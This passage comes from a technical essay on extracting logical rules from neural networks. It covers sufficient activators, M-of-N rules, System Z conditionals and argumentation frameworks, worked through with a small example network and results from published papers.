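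The MofN rules agreed with the promoter network on 98% of the sequences it classified correctly, but on only 10% of those it got wrong. Towell and Shavlik think dropping weak links removes some of the network's overfitting, its reliance on accidental patterns in the training examples. That can make the rules better classifiers, but it also makes them a poor explanation of the network's mistakes. A sufficient activator cannot differ from its network in this way, because the neuron is active whenever the activator's conditions hold, whether or not that is the correct answer.

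In the second of the MONK's problems, a set of artificial tests, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of its six attributes have a particular value. Writing this as ordinary rules takes 15 rules with six conditions each, but it can be written as a single M-of-N rule, "at least two of these six, and not at least three". Whenever MofN could learn this problem from a faulty set of starting rules, it extracted the correct rule.

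Alexander and Mozer also sort inputs by weight in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*. A neuron with 20 inputs could match any of more than 46 billion M-of-N expressions. If the inputs are −1 or 1, only the N largest weights need checking for each choice of M and N, which leaves 110 candidates. Alexander and Mozer then choose the candidate closest to the neuron's actual weights. For promoters, this produced a single M-of-N rule that was right on 87.6% of new sequences, compared with 94.2% for the network. For predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes, the rules were right 95.9% of the time and the network 95.7%. Each rule is only the closest simple description of a neuron, so the two are not guaranteed to agree on every input.

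### Which layers have short rules

The networks of the 1990s were small, but Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, extracted M-of-N rules from deep image classifiers, one layer at a time. Their search also adds inputs in order of weight, which they note is optimal if the inputs can occur in every combination. This order is only a heuristic for real data, where some inputs are strongly correlated. They score each rule by its error on example inputs plus a penalty for its length, so a larger penalty gives shorter and usually less accurate rules.

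Rules for the final layer were short and accurate. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they matched the final layer 99.6% of the time without a length penalty. A small penalty lowered this to 98.7% but cut the complexity score from 0.7 to 0.06, where 1 is the most complex. Some rules used only 3 of the layer's 128 inputs. These percentages need a baseline, because if an output neuron is on for one digit in ten, a rule that always gives "off" is right 90% of the time.

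The hidden layers were much harder, and for some of them no rule of any length was accurate. The layer just before the final one was the worst in the two networks trained in the usual way. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that many of its inputs were too weak individually to belong in a rule but had a large effect together. A third network's earlier layers learned to reconstruct images before its final layer was trained to classify them. In that network, even the final layer had no accurate rules of any length.

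A more recent approach builds a tree instead of a list of rules. Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks*, trace the activations that each input produces through the layers, turn them into a path, and combine the paths of different inputs into one decision tree. They built a prototype that does this for feedforward and convolutional networks. The results of Barceló and colleagues imply that no program can convert every network into an equivalent tree in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Checking a sufficient reason takes polynomial time for a tree, so such a program would make the check possible in polynomial time for networks too, which would imply that P equals NP.

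### An estimate for wide layers

The following calculation estimates how large a smallest activator would be in a layer as wide as those in modern networks. It assumes a logistic neuron with many parents, no bias, and weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero.

About half the weights are negative, so S, the sum of their sizes, is about half the combined size of all the weights. In a very wide layer S is much larger than the total that the neuron needs to be active, and the threshold is close to S/(1 − τ). The chosen parents must therefore hold a share of 1/(2(1 − τ)) of the combined size. The largest-first search takes every weight more than t standard deviations from zero, and for a Gaussian distribution those weights hold a share of e^(−t²/2). Setting the two shares equal gives

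t = √(2 ln(2(1 − τ)))

| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the combined weight size required | 56% | 71% |
| Cut-off t, in standard deviations | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| Parents in the smallest activator | 28% | 41% |
| Number out of 4,096 parents | about 1,100 | about 1,700 |

The smallest inactivators are the same size, by symmetry. The higher tolerance requires more parents because an active parent might contribute only 70% of its weight instead of 90%. The neuron also has to reach a lower total, but in a wide layer this reduces the number of parents by less than the smaller contributions increase it.

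The figures are limits for very wide layers, and at realistic weight sizes the activators are slightly larger. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1/64, a common starting scale for 4,096 parents, the figures rise to about 1,300 and 1,800. At τ = 0.1 the neuron is active once its total reaches 2.2, but with every parent open the total can fall to about −25.5, and most of the activator is needed to rule that out. An explanation with over a thousand conditions is too long to read, and it applies only when all of them hold.

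If training produced more very large and very small weights, as in a Laplace distribution, the same calculation would give 22% and 35% of parents, only a modest improvement. Weights of exactly zero help much more, because those parents drop out. If 95% of the weights were zero and the rest Gaussian, about 205 parents would remain, and the smallest activators would have roughly 57 and 84 members, plus a few more if the weights were small.

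Weights close to zero do not have the same effect as weights of exactly zero. Suppose ten of the 4,096 parents have a weight of 5, and the rest are split equally between weights of 0.01 and −0.01. The small negative weights add up to about −20.4, so at τ = 0.1 the threshold is 25.1 and the smallest activator needs six of the ten large parents. Setting the small weights to zero would lower the threshold to 2.4, so one large parent would be enough. But that parent would guarantee activation only in the pruned network. In the original network, it could be active while the neuron was off.

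## What "regardless of the input" can mean

Wilhelm and colleagues describe sufficient activators as independent of the input. How strong this claim is depends on which values stay fixed and which can vary. A tiny network in Bassan and Katz's *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) shows the differences. It has two classes and three inputs, each 0 or 1. It puts (1, 1, 1) in class 1, and the class stays the same if only the third input changes, or if the third stays at 1 and the other two change. It puts (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in class 2.

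A local sufficient reason for an input is a set of its features that, when held at their current values, guarantees the same output whatever values the other features take. For (1, 1, 1), the first two features form a local sufficient reason, and so does the third by itself.

An absolute explanation states feature values directly, without referring to a particular input, for example "if the third input is 1, the class is 1". *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses the term for a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a prediction for every input that has them. In the paper's main example, a model predicts whether a customer should wait for a restaurant table. One absolute explanation of "wait" is that the restaurant has "some" patrons and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.

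A global sufficient reason lists features without values, because it has to pass the local test for every input. In the tiny network, only the full set of three features passes, because changing any one of them can change the output. Changing the first feature does so between (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the second between (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the third between (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The set could leave out a fourth feature that had no effect on the output.

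In the formulas below, f is the network's output, S is the set of features, x and z are inputs, v is a list of stated values, and c is a class.

| Claim | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local sufficient reason | for this x and every z: f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) | at (1, 1, 1), the third input |
| Absolute explanation | for every z: f(v on S, z elsewhere) = c | "the third input is 1" guarantees class 1 |
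| Global sufficient reason | for every x and every z: f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) | all three inputs |

A sufficient activator is a kind of absolute explanation. It explains a neuron's state rather than a class, using the neuron's parents rather than the input features. A local sufficient reason with its values written out also holds for every input that matches those values, but an activator applies more widely because it uses ranges. For example, "not over 60 minutes" covers several possible waiting times.

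Calautti and colleagues' "global sufficient reasons" are absolute explanations too, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* notes that other work calls these "global abductive explanations".

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* also proves that a function has only one subset-minimal global sufficient reason, although it can have exponentially many minimal local ones. If S and T are both global sufficient reasons, and inputs x and z agree on the features S and T share, then some third input matches x on S and z on T. This input has the same output as x because they agree on S, and the same output as z because they agree on T. So x and z have the same output, which means the shared features are also a global sufficient reason. Dropping unneeded features one at a time therefore gives the same set in any order, whereas for activators the order can change the result.

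This proof requires the third input to be permitted. If two features are equal in every permitted input, and the output equals one of them, then either feature alone is a minimal global sufficient reason.

Global claims about a single neuron are also harder to check. Checking a local or absolute claim takes one pass through the weights, but *Local vs. Global Interpretability* shows that checking a global one is co-NP-complete. The check must rule out every setting of the fixed features that leaves the total close enough to the threshold for the open features to push it across. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given target. For multilayer networks, finding the smallest set is easier in the global case (co-NP-complete) than in the local one (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), because there is only one minimal set to find.

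### Free values and reachable values

The test for an activator uses free values, which let the open parents vary independently between 0 and 1. Reachable values are only the combinations that some permitted input produces. Using free rather than reachable values makes no difference for N1,1, because its parents are the inputs themselves, but it can make a large difference for an output neuron, because the hidden neurons all depend on the same inputs.

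The following calculation uses the published weights of the example network to find the lowest total that N2,2 can receive. At τ = 0.3, N2,2 is active if its total is at least 0.847. The total is

1.31 × N1,0 + 1.46 × N1,1 − 0.14 × N1,2

With free values, setting the parents to 0, 0 and 1 gives the lowest total, −0.14, and so an output of 0.465.

A more careful estimate first works out how low or high each parent can go when the inputs lie between 0 and 1. The total at N1,0 is lowest at the input (1, 0, 1), where it is −1.27 − 0.91 = −2.18 and the output is 0.102. N1,1 is lowest at (0, 0, 1), with a total of −0.09 and an output of 0.478. N1,2 is highest at (0, 1, 1), with a total of 2.23 and an output of 0.903. These interval bounds give

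1.31 × 0.102 + 1.46 × 0.478 − 0.14 × 0.903 ≈ 0.704

The output is then 0.669, still below 0.7. But the three extremes occur at three different inputs, so no single input produces this total.

Finding the exact minimum requires following each input through the whole network. Raising the third input lowers N1,0 and N1,1 and raises N1,2. All three changes lower the total at N2,2, so the worst value of the third input is 1. Raising the second input raises the total, because the gain through N1,0 is always much larger than the loss from raising N1,2, which has a negative weight. The worst value of the second input is therefore 0.

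The first input lowers N1,0 and raises N1,1, and near zero these effects almost cancel. The lowest point is at about 0.01, where the total is the same to three decimals as at 0. At (0, 0, 1) the parents output 0.287, 0.478 and 0.877:

1.31 × 0.287 + 1.46 × 0.478 − 0.14 × 0.877 ≈ 0.950

That gives an output of 0.721, so N2,2 is active for every permitted input.

| | Free values | Interval bounds | Reachable values |
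|---|---|---|---|
| N1,0 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.287 |
| N1,1 | 0 | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| N1,2 | 1 | 0.903 | 0.877 |
| Lowest total at N2,2 | −0.14 | 0.704 | 0.950 |
| Lowest output | 0.465 | 0.669 | 0.721 |
| Minimal activators at τ = 0.3 | N1,1 active; or N1,0 active and N1,2 inactive | N1,1 active; or N1,0 active | the empty set |

N2,2 is therefore active for every input, so its true minimal condition is empty, although the test with free values lists two activators. Each activator does guarantee that N2,2 is active, but the rule "N2,2 is active if N1,1 is active" suggests that N2,2 might otherwise be inactive. If N2,2 stood for a therapy, the network would recommend it to every patient, and the two rules would not show this.

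The second activator in the free-values column never applies, because it requires N1,2 to be at most 0.3 and N1,2 never falls below 0.392. With interval bounds, the requirement on N1,2 disappears and N1,0 alone is sufficient.

N2,0 has the opposite problem. Its only activator requires N1,1 to be inactive, but N1,1 never falls below 0.478. Interval bounds show that N2,0 cannot be active at all, since its total never exceeds

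1.62 × 0.774 − 1.19 × 0.478 + 0.14 × 0.903 ≈ 0.812

and its output therefore never exceeds 0.693. The only inactivator of N2,1 requires the same impossible states. Of the four minimal conditions that the free-value test gives for the output layer, only "N1,1 is active" ever applies.

These results depend on the limits on the inputs. At (0, 0, 2), where the third input is outside its range, N2,2 outputs only 0.670 and is ambiguous. At (−1, 0, 0.3), the hidden neurons output 0.730, 0.282 and 0.737, so the activator of N2,0 applies and N2,0 is active with an output of 0.721. If the inputs could be any real numbers, they could produce every combination of hidden outputs strictly between 0 and 1, because the equations for the three hidden totals can be solved for the three inputs. This is not possible in a layer with more neurons than the network has inputs. With three inputs and 100 hidden neurons,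 for example, the reachable hidden outputs form only a three-dimensional surface in a 100-dimensional space, however large the inputs become.

### Direct, strong and weak sufficiency

Philosophers of causation make a similar distinction. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, defines three kinds of sufficiency for causal models, in which equations determine each variable from others. All three ask what happens when someone sets certain variables to chosen values:

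- Direct sufficiency means that the result follows whatever values all the other variables take, even if someone sets those too.
- Strong sufficiency means that the result follows through a chain of intermediate variables, as long as nobody interferes with the chain. Variables outside the chain can take any value.
- Weak sufficiency means that the result follows if nobody interferes with any other variable, whatever the background conditions.

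Direct sufficiency implies strong sufficiency, which in turn implies weak sufficiency.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) shows why this matters in practice with a loan example. A bank grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for the loan. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are weakly and strongly sufficient, but not directly sufficient. They produce savings of 40,000 and a score of 250,000, which is enough for the loan, but an applicant who then spends 20,000 of the savings has a score of 150,000 and does not get it. Beckers concludes that an explanation should specify which variables have to be left alone.

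A sufficient activator is directly sufficient, except that it fixes ranges where Beckers fixes exact values. If N1,1 is at least 0.7, N2,2 is active even if we clamp the other two hidden neurons to arbitrary values between 0 and 1. Beckers also proves that a minimal directly sufficient set for a variable can contain only that variable's parents, which is consistent with activators going back only one layer.

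Active first and second inputs are strongly but not directly sufficient for N2,2 to be active. They activate N1,1, which activates N2,2, but clamping the hidden neurons to 0, 0 and 1 would make N2,2 inactive. The empty set is weakly sufficient for N2,2 because the neuron is active for every permitted input when no neurons are clamped.

For non-empty sets of hidden neurons, weak sufficiency still differs from a guarantee over reachable values. Clamping N1,1 to 0.7 while the other hidden neurons respond to an input can create a combination of values that no input would produce. A guarantee over reachable values excludes such combinations because it covers only inputs that bring N1,1 to 0.7 or more. It is therefore weaker than weak sufficiency, and it describes which neurons are active together without implying that switching on one would switch on the other.

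Beckers proves that direct, strong and weak sufficiency are equivalent if the input variables do not affect each other. This result applies to the first hidden layer of the example network, whose parents can vary independently, but not to the output layer, because the hidden neurons depend on shared inputs.

### Which values should a guarantee cover?

Free values have practical advantages. The test needs only one neuron's weights and bias, so an analyst can run it without data and without knowing what the earlier layers compute. The result also remains true if the inputs change. "N1,1 is active" still guarantees that N2,2 is active for any real inputs, including (0, 0, 2), where "N2,2 is always active" is false. Retraining only the first layer would not change the activators of N2,2 either, since logistic outputs would still lie between 0 and 1. Direct sufficiency is also useful to researchers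 who plan to clamp neurons, because the guarantee still holds when they do.

The main objection to free values is that they include combinations of values the network never produces. A guarantee over free values also holds over reachable values, so the test never gives a false guarantee. But it can miss true guarantees, add unnecessary conditions and list rules that never apply. All three happen in a network with only nine neurons, and the problem is probably worse in wide layers. In the earlier estimate for 4,096 parents, most of the activator served to rule out a total of about −25.5, which requires every parent to take its worst value at once. That may be impossible if the parents all depend on the same inputs.

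Reachable values are the better standard for describing what a network does on its permitted inputs, but they take much more computation to check because the analyst has to search the input space instead of adding up weights. The exact minimum for N2,2 was easy to find only because the network has three inputs, two of which have effects that never change direction. For larger networks, this is a task for verification tools. Interval bounds are a compromise that needs one pass through the network. In the example, they were tight enough to remove an unnecessary condition and prove that N2,0 is never active, but slightly too loose to prove that N2,2 is always active.

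"Independent of the input" therefore accurately describes the link between an activator and its neuron. Whether the activator's conditions hold, and whether they are needed, still depends on the input.

### Guarantees for a region or a probability

Explanations can also be shorter if they don't have to guarantee the prediction for all values of the other features. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three versions of a local sufficient reason. A robust reason must preserve the prediction only for inputs within a set distance of the given input. A probabilistic reason must preserve it with high probability when the other features vary at random. A baseline reason must preserve it when the other features take a single set of default values, such as the mask token that some language models use for a missing word.

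*Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024) takes its title from explanations that are limited to a region around an input. The size of the region strongly affects the result. At (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), N1,1 has a total of 1.458 and needs 0.847 to be active. If all three inputs can move by up to 0.33, the total can fall by at most 0.33 × 1.81 ≈ 0.60, so N1,1 stays active and the explanation is empty. If they can move by up to 0.6, the total can drop below the threshold, but fixing the first input is enough to prevent this. With the full range from 0 to 1, the first two inputs both have to stay fixed. An empty explanation here means only that the decision is stable nearby, not that the inputs don't matter further away.

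These weaker versions are not necessarily easier to find. In the same 2025 paper, Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason of a ReLU network is NP-complete for the baseline version, Σ₂ᵖ-complete for the robust version and NP-hard for the probabilistic version. They also point out that combining fixed values from one input with values from elsewhere can produce unrealistic inputs, on which the network's response may be misleading. This is the same problem as with free values, but in the input layer.

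*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the best-known probabilistic version. An anchor is a rule that a given input satisfies and that usually preserves the model's prediction. The rule's precision is the share of similar inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction. It must reach a chosen threshold, generally 0.95 in the paper. For example, a model classifies the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". To test it, the method replaces the other words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings, and checks how often the prediction stays positive.

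The method needs only the model's outputs, not its weights. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, choosing the one that gives the highest estimated precision. Calculating the true precision usually takes too much computation, so the method samples inputs until there is enough evidence that the rule's precision is above or below the requirement. Among rules that pass, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with the largest coverage, meaning the share of all sampled inputs it applies to.

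Coverage shows the weakness of N2,2's activators. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, N1,1 is active for about 46% of them. The rule "N1,1 is active" therefore has 100% precision and 46% coverage, while the empty rule has 100% for both.

Precision depends heavily on which inputs the analyst samples. "The first input is active" is not a sufficient activator of N1,1, but it has a precision of about 85% when the inputs are evenly spread. If the second input only ranges from 0 to 0.2, the precision falls to about 36%, although the network is unchanged. A sufficient activator has a precision of 100% under both distributions.

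Adding a condition can also make a probabilistic explanation worse, which never happens with an activator. N1,1 is active at the input (0.9, 0.1, 0). If the first input stays at 0.9 and the others vary evenly, N1,1 remains active about 91% of the time. Also fixing the second input at 0.1 reduces this to about 59%, because most other values of that input do more to keep N1,1 active. Bassan and colleagues show that local explanations in general lack this kind of regularity and that global ones have it, which allows efficient algorithms for some of the global ones.

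Beckers raises a different objection to using anchors as a guide to action. In the loan example, everyone with savings above 1,000,000 also rents a safety deposit box, so having a box predicts a loan perfectly, but renting one would not help an applicant get the loan. Similarly, sampling might show that one hidden neuron is active whenever another is because both respond to the same inputs, even if the weight between them is zero.

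## From single neurons to the decision of a whole network

A sufficient activator covers one step, from a layer to a neuron in the next layer. To explain a class in terms of the inputs, an analyst has to chain several steps together. Wilhelm and colleagues therefore give each neuron up to two rules: it is active if one of its minimal activators holds, and inactive if one of its minimal inactivators holds. A neuron with no activators or no inactivators gets no rule of that kind. The rules together form what they call a belief base. For the example network at τ = 0.3, it contains six rules:

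| Neuron | State | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| N1,0 | inactive | N0,0 and N0,2 active, N0,1 inactive |
| N1,1 | active | N0,0 and N0,1 active |
| N1,2 | active | N0,2 active |
| N2,0 | active | N1,0 and N1,2 active, N1,1 inactive |
| N2,1 | inactive | N1,0 and N1,2 active, N1,1 inactive |
| N2,2 | active | N1,1 active; or N1,0 active and N1,2 inactive |

For the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), the first two inputs are active, so N1,1 is active by the second rule, and N2,2 is then active by the last rule. These two rules combine into an explanation of the class without hidden neurons. If the first two inputs are both at least 0.7, the network assigns the class of N2,2.

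### Conditionals and System Z

Wilhelm and colleagues write each rule as a conditional, a statement of the form "if A, then usually B", which allows exceptions. In a standard example, birds usually fly, penguins are usually birds, and penguins usually do not fly. If these were strict rules, a penguin would both fly and not fly.

System Z, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1990, avoids the contradiction by giving priority to more specific rules. A possible world is one way of making the basic statements true or false. A rule goes on level 0 if some possible world confirms it without breaking any other rule. System Z then sets the level-0 rules aside and sorts the rest in the same way. "Birds fly" is on level 0, because a flying bird that is not a penguin breaks no rule. The two penguin rules are on level 1, because every world with a penguin breaks at least one of the three rules.

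A world that breaks no rule has rank 0. Any other world has a rank one higher than the level of the highest rule it breaks, and worlds with higher ranks are less plausible. B follows from A if the most plausible world with A and B has a lower rank than the most plausible world with A but not B. For example, a world with a penguin that is a bird and cannot fly has rank 1, and a world with a penguin that can fly has rank 2, so it follows that penguins do not fly.

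For a network, a world specifies whether each neuron is on or off. The example network has nine neurons, so there are 512 worlds. All six rules are on level 0. Among the worlds with the first two inputs on and the third off, the lowest rank is 0 if N2,2 is on and 1 if it is off, so System Z assigns the class of N2,2.

Each additional neuron doubles the number of worlds, so a network with 30 neurons has more than a billion worlds. Beierle, Spang and Haldimann call this growth a major challenge in *Using SAT and Partial MaxSAT for Reasoning with System Z* and use logic solvers to deal with it.

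A belief base is consistent if some ranking of the worlds accepts all its rules. Wilhelm and colleagues prove that their belief base is always consistent. The main step is to show that an activator and an inactivator of the same neuron can never both hold. If they did, the neuron's output would have to be at least 1 − τ and at most τ, which is impossible when τ is below 0.5. Starting from any states of one layer, one can therefore fill in the later layers one by one without breaking a rule.

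This also means that every combination of input states fits at least one world of rank 0. For classification, System Z therefore gives the same answers as ordinary logic, and the word "usually" has no effect.

The difference matters only if someone interferes with the network. Suppose the first two inputs are active, and a researcher clamps N1,0 and N1,2 on and N1,1 off. The activator of N2,0 holds, so N2,0 is guaranteed to be active. But the clamped state of N1,1 breaks a rule, so every matching world has rank 1, whether N2,0 is on or off, and System Z cannot be used to infer the state of N2,0. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest lexicographic closure as one alternative for future work. It also considers how many rules a world breaks, and would support the inference that N2,0 is active.

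### Do the rules agree with the network?

The central result in the 2024 paper is that the belief base "does not invent inferences", meaning that if System Z assigns an input to a class or rules the class out, the network does too. The argument is straightforward if one applies the rules from the inputs forward and uses each rule only after earlier steps have established its condition. The input states are correct by definition. If the states of one layer are correct, then every state derived for the next layer is also correct, by the definition of an activator.

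Further conclusions follow in System Z, however, because its worlds have no ambiguous neurons. Suppose an input A feeds two hidden neurons. H1 has a weight of 20 and a bias of −13, and H2 has a weight of −20 and a bias of 7. Both feed an output neuron O with weights of 10 and a bias of −6. At τ = 0.3, H1 is active if A is active, H2 is active if A is inactive, and O is active if either H1 or H2 is. In every world that breaks no rule, A is either active or inactive, and O is active in both cases. System Z therefore implies that O is active even when A is ambiguous. But if A is 0.5, each hidden neuron outputs about 0.047 and O outputs 0.006.

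The result is therefore false as stated. The proof assumes that when the rules yield a class, the input satisfies one of the activators of that class's neuron, but here it satisfies neither. In deeper networks, an ambiguous hidden neuron can cause the same error even when every input is clearly on or off. Applying the rules strictly forward avoids the problem. In the example network, both methods give the same classifications.

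### What the rules miss

Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that the belief base reflects the most important information flow in the network, but this rests on their mistaken remark that every neuron that can be activated has a sufficient activator. N1,0 has none, so no rule can establish that it is active. The rules for N2,0 and N2,1 and the second half of the rule for N2,2 all require N1,0 to be active, so a forward chain can never use them.

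The only complete remaining chain runs through N1,1, so the rules assign the class of N2,2 only when the first two inputs are both at least 0.7. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rules cover 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them, although N2,2 is active for every input. N1,1 is active for about 46% of inputs, but its rule detects only 9% because it does not cover inputs such as (0.5, 0.5, 0). For the other 54%, N2,2 is active but N1,1 is not.

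Raising τ makes the rules apply more often. The following table gives the results of recalculating the whole belief base at three tolerances:

| τ | Output needed to be active | When the rules assign the class of N2,2 | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | never | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | first two inputs active | 9% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | first input active; or second active and third inactive | 49.6% |

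At a tolerance of τ = 0.2, the rules assign no class even to the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), for which N2,2 outputs 0.844. The first complete chain appears at a tolerance of about 0.29, so the paper's value of 0.3 is barely high enough for its example to work.

The greater coverage at τ = 0.4 comes with a weaker guarantee, because a class assignment now means only that the output is at least 0.6. If a doctor used such a network to choose therapies, 0.6 might be too low to act on. The rules also miss new cases at the higher tolerance. For example, N2,0 outputs 0.625 at (0, 1, 0), which now counts as active, but no chain of rules leads to it. The rules neither assign nor rule out the classes of N2,0 and N2,1 at any tolerance.

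The problem is probably worse in wide layers. In the earlier estimate for neurons with many Gaussian weights, an activator at τ = 0.3 had to contain 71% of the combined weight size. If the parents vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, only about 30% of them are in their helpful state for a given input, and they account for about 30% of the combined weight size. Even if every parent were either 0 or 1 with equal probability, the share would be only about half. In a very wide layer, almost no input would satisfy any activator. Training could change this by making weights and typical inputs fit each other, but Wilhelm and colleagues report no experiment on a trained network, so it is unknown how often such rules apply in practice.

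### One rule per connection

A simpler way to turn a network into rules is to write one rule for each connection. Wilhelm and colleagues call these rules synaptic conditionals and use them for comparison. A forward rule goes from parent to child. For example, if N1,1 is active, then N2,2 is usually active, because the weight between them is positive. If the weight is negative, an active parent usually means an inactive child. A backward rule goes from child to parent, so if N2,2 is active, N1,1 usually is too. The example network has 18 connections and therefore 18 rules in each direction. The rules for each direction are consistent as long as the two directions are not mixed.

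Both sets fail at the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1). In the forward set, the active first input implies that N1,0 is inactive, while the active second input implies that it is active. Every world with these inputs therefore breaks a rule and has rank 1, so System Z draws no conclusion about N2,2. In the backward set, an active N2,2 implies that N1,0 is active, which in turn implies that the first input is inactive. Since the first input is active, every world in which N2,2 is active breaks a rule. No rule is broken if all the hidden and output neurons are inactive, so System Z wrongly concludes that N2,2 is inactive.

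These rules record the sign of each weight but not its size. The weight of −0.14 from N1,2 to N2,2 produces a rule that counts as much as the one from the weight of 1.46 from N1,1. With sufficient activators, the sizes determine which parents are enough together, but the resulting activators don't include the sizes.

The synaptic rules simplify an approach that keeps the sizes of the weights. *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2020) attaches a number to each statement about what is typical. *A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality* (Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, 2024) gives a later example, with three statements about typical students. That they are young has weight 80, that they have classes has weight 90, and that they have a scholarship has weight −20, which marks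 it as implausible. A young student with classes and no scholarship scores 80 + 90 = 170. An older student with classes and a scholarship scores 90 − 20 = 70 and is less typical.

A network fits this scheme directly. Each connection becomes a weighted statement, such as "Typical inputs for N2,2 activate N1,1" with weight 1.46. For a given input, a neuron's total is the sum of its parents' outputs, each multiplied by its weight. The activation function turns this total into the degree to which the input belongs to the neuron's category. Alviano and colleagues prove that the network's behaviour satisfies the weighted rules, and that anything that satisfies the rules in the required way also satisfies the network's equations.

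Translating a network into weighted rules loses nothing, but the description is as large as the network. Alviano and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 50 and 25 neurons to recognise happy faces from the intensities of 17 facial muscle movements. Its translation had 2,201 rules, one for each connection and bias. To make reasoning feasible, they rounded every value to one of six levels from 0 to 1, which still left more than 10¹³ possible inputs.

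They then asked what the network treats as a typical happy face. One possible answer was that either the cheek raiser or the lip corner puller, the muscle used for smiling, has an intensity of at least 3/5. This was true of all 390 typical happy faces in the test set, but a logic solver searching all possible inputs found a counterexample. The solver could confirm the statement only with the minimum lowered to 1/5. For a similar statement about four muscle movements, it confirmed a minimum of 1/5 within minutes and refuted 4/5 within seconds, but produced no result for 2/5 or 3/5 after hours.

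A network with a single hidden layer of eight neurons was about as accurate and needed only about 150 rules, and the solver checked the same statements in seconds. The weighted rules can therefore be used to answer questions that sufficient activators cannot settle, but the search this requires quickly becomes slow as the network grows.

### Neurons as arguments

In *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, Potyka (2020) describes a network as a debate in which each neuron is an argument. One argument supports another if the weight between them is positive and attacks it if the weight is negative. Each argument starts with a base score, which is its strength before the others are considered. For a logistic neuron, the base score is the logistic function of its bias. Every bias in the example network is 0, so N2,2 starts at 0.5. N1,0 and N1,1 support it, N1,2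 weakly attacks it, and its final strength at (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) is 0.844.

In a layered network, these final strengths are exactly the neurons' outputs. Potyka also shows that they meet researchers' standards for argument strengths almost perfectly, but notes that the networks remain hard to understand because they are so large and dense. *Deep Arguing* (2026) still calculates strengths this way.

SpArX, a method by Ayoobi and colleagues, shrinks the network before translating it into arguments. It merges hidden neurons that respond similarly to a set of examples. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, modify this step to limit the error that builds up over many layers. They merge the neurons in one layer, giving each new neuron the average of the old incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing ones. They then run the examples through the changed layer before grouping the neurons in the next, so the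 new groups account for errors from earlier merges.

Kim and Lee tested this on 569 breast cancer samples with networks of 5, 10 and 20 hidden layers. In every case, their method had smaller errors than merging all the layers at once. For 20 layers of 100 neurons, the error in the outputs fell from 0.0131 to 0.0104, and the error in the hidden neurons fell from 0.4342 to 0.4084, a reduction of only about 6%. Both errors come from squared differences on the examples, so they do not limit the error on any other input.

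Wilhelm and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by extracting rules from a merged network or by using their rules to build simpler argumentation frameworks. Merging would give neurons fewer parents, which would make their activators easier to list. But the guarantees would apply to the merged network, and extending them to the original would require a proven limit on how much the two networks can differ.

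## Necessary neurons and the choice among several sufficient sets

A sufficient activator need not be necessary, because the neuron may also be active without it. For example, "N1,1 is active" is sufficient for N2,2 to be active. But if the three hidden neurons output 1, 0 and 0, N1,1 is off and N2,2 still has a total of 1.31 and an output of 0.788.

Wilhelm and colleagues list "necessary (in)activators" as future work, hoping that necessary and sufficient conditions together will bound the network's classifications from both sides. No later paper seems to define necessary activators. The closest published idea is the global necessary reason, a condition that every input in a given class meets. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025) study it in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*. A single input in the class that fails the condition refutes it. But such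 an input can be hard to find, and Calautti and colleagues show that checking a condition is co-NP-complete for multilayer networks.

For a single neuron, adding up weights is enough. Let R again be the combined size of the positive weights, so that the highest possible total is β + R. If a parent with weight w falls just short of its helpful state, the highest total drops by τ × |w|. The helpful state of that parent is therefore necessary exactly when

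β + R − τ × |w| ≤ ln((1 − τ)/τ)

For N2,1 at τ = 0.3, R is 1.15 and the right-hand side is 0.847, so a parent is necessary if its weight is at least about 1.01 in size. N1,1 (weight 1.15) must therefore be active and N1,2 (−1.18) must be inactive, while the weight of N1,0 (−0.96) is slightly too small. N2,1 has these two necessary conditions although it has no sufficient activator. N1,2 never falls below 0.392 for any permitted input, so the second condition is never met and the network never assigns the class of N2,1. The rules built from sufficient activators could not establish this.

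N2,2 has no necessary parents, since a necessary parent would need a weight of at least 6.4 in magnitude and none of its parents has a weight that large. In a wide layer, R is usually far larger than any single weight, so necessary parents should be rare there.

### Blocking sets

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. A blocking set for a neuron is a set of parents that is a hitting set for the neuron's minimal sufficient activators. When none of the parents in a blocking set is in its helpful state, no sufficient activator applies, so none guarantees that the neuron activates.

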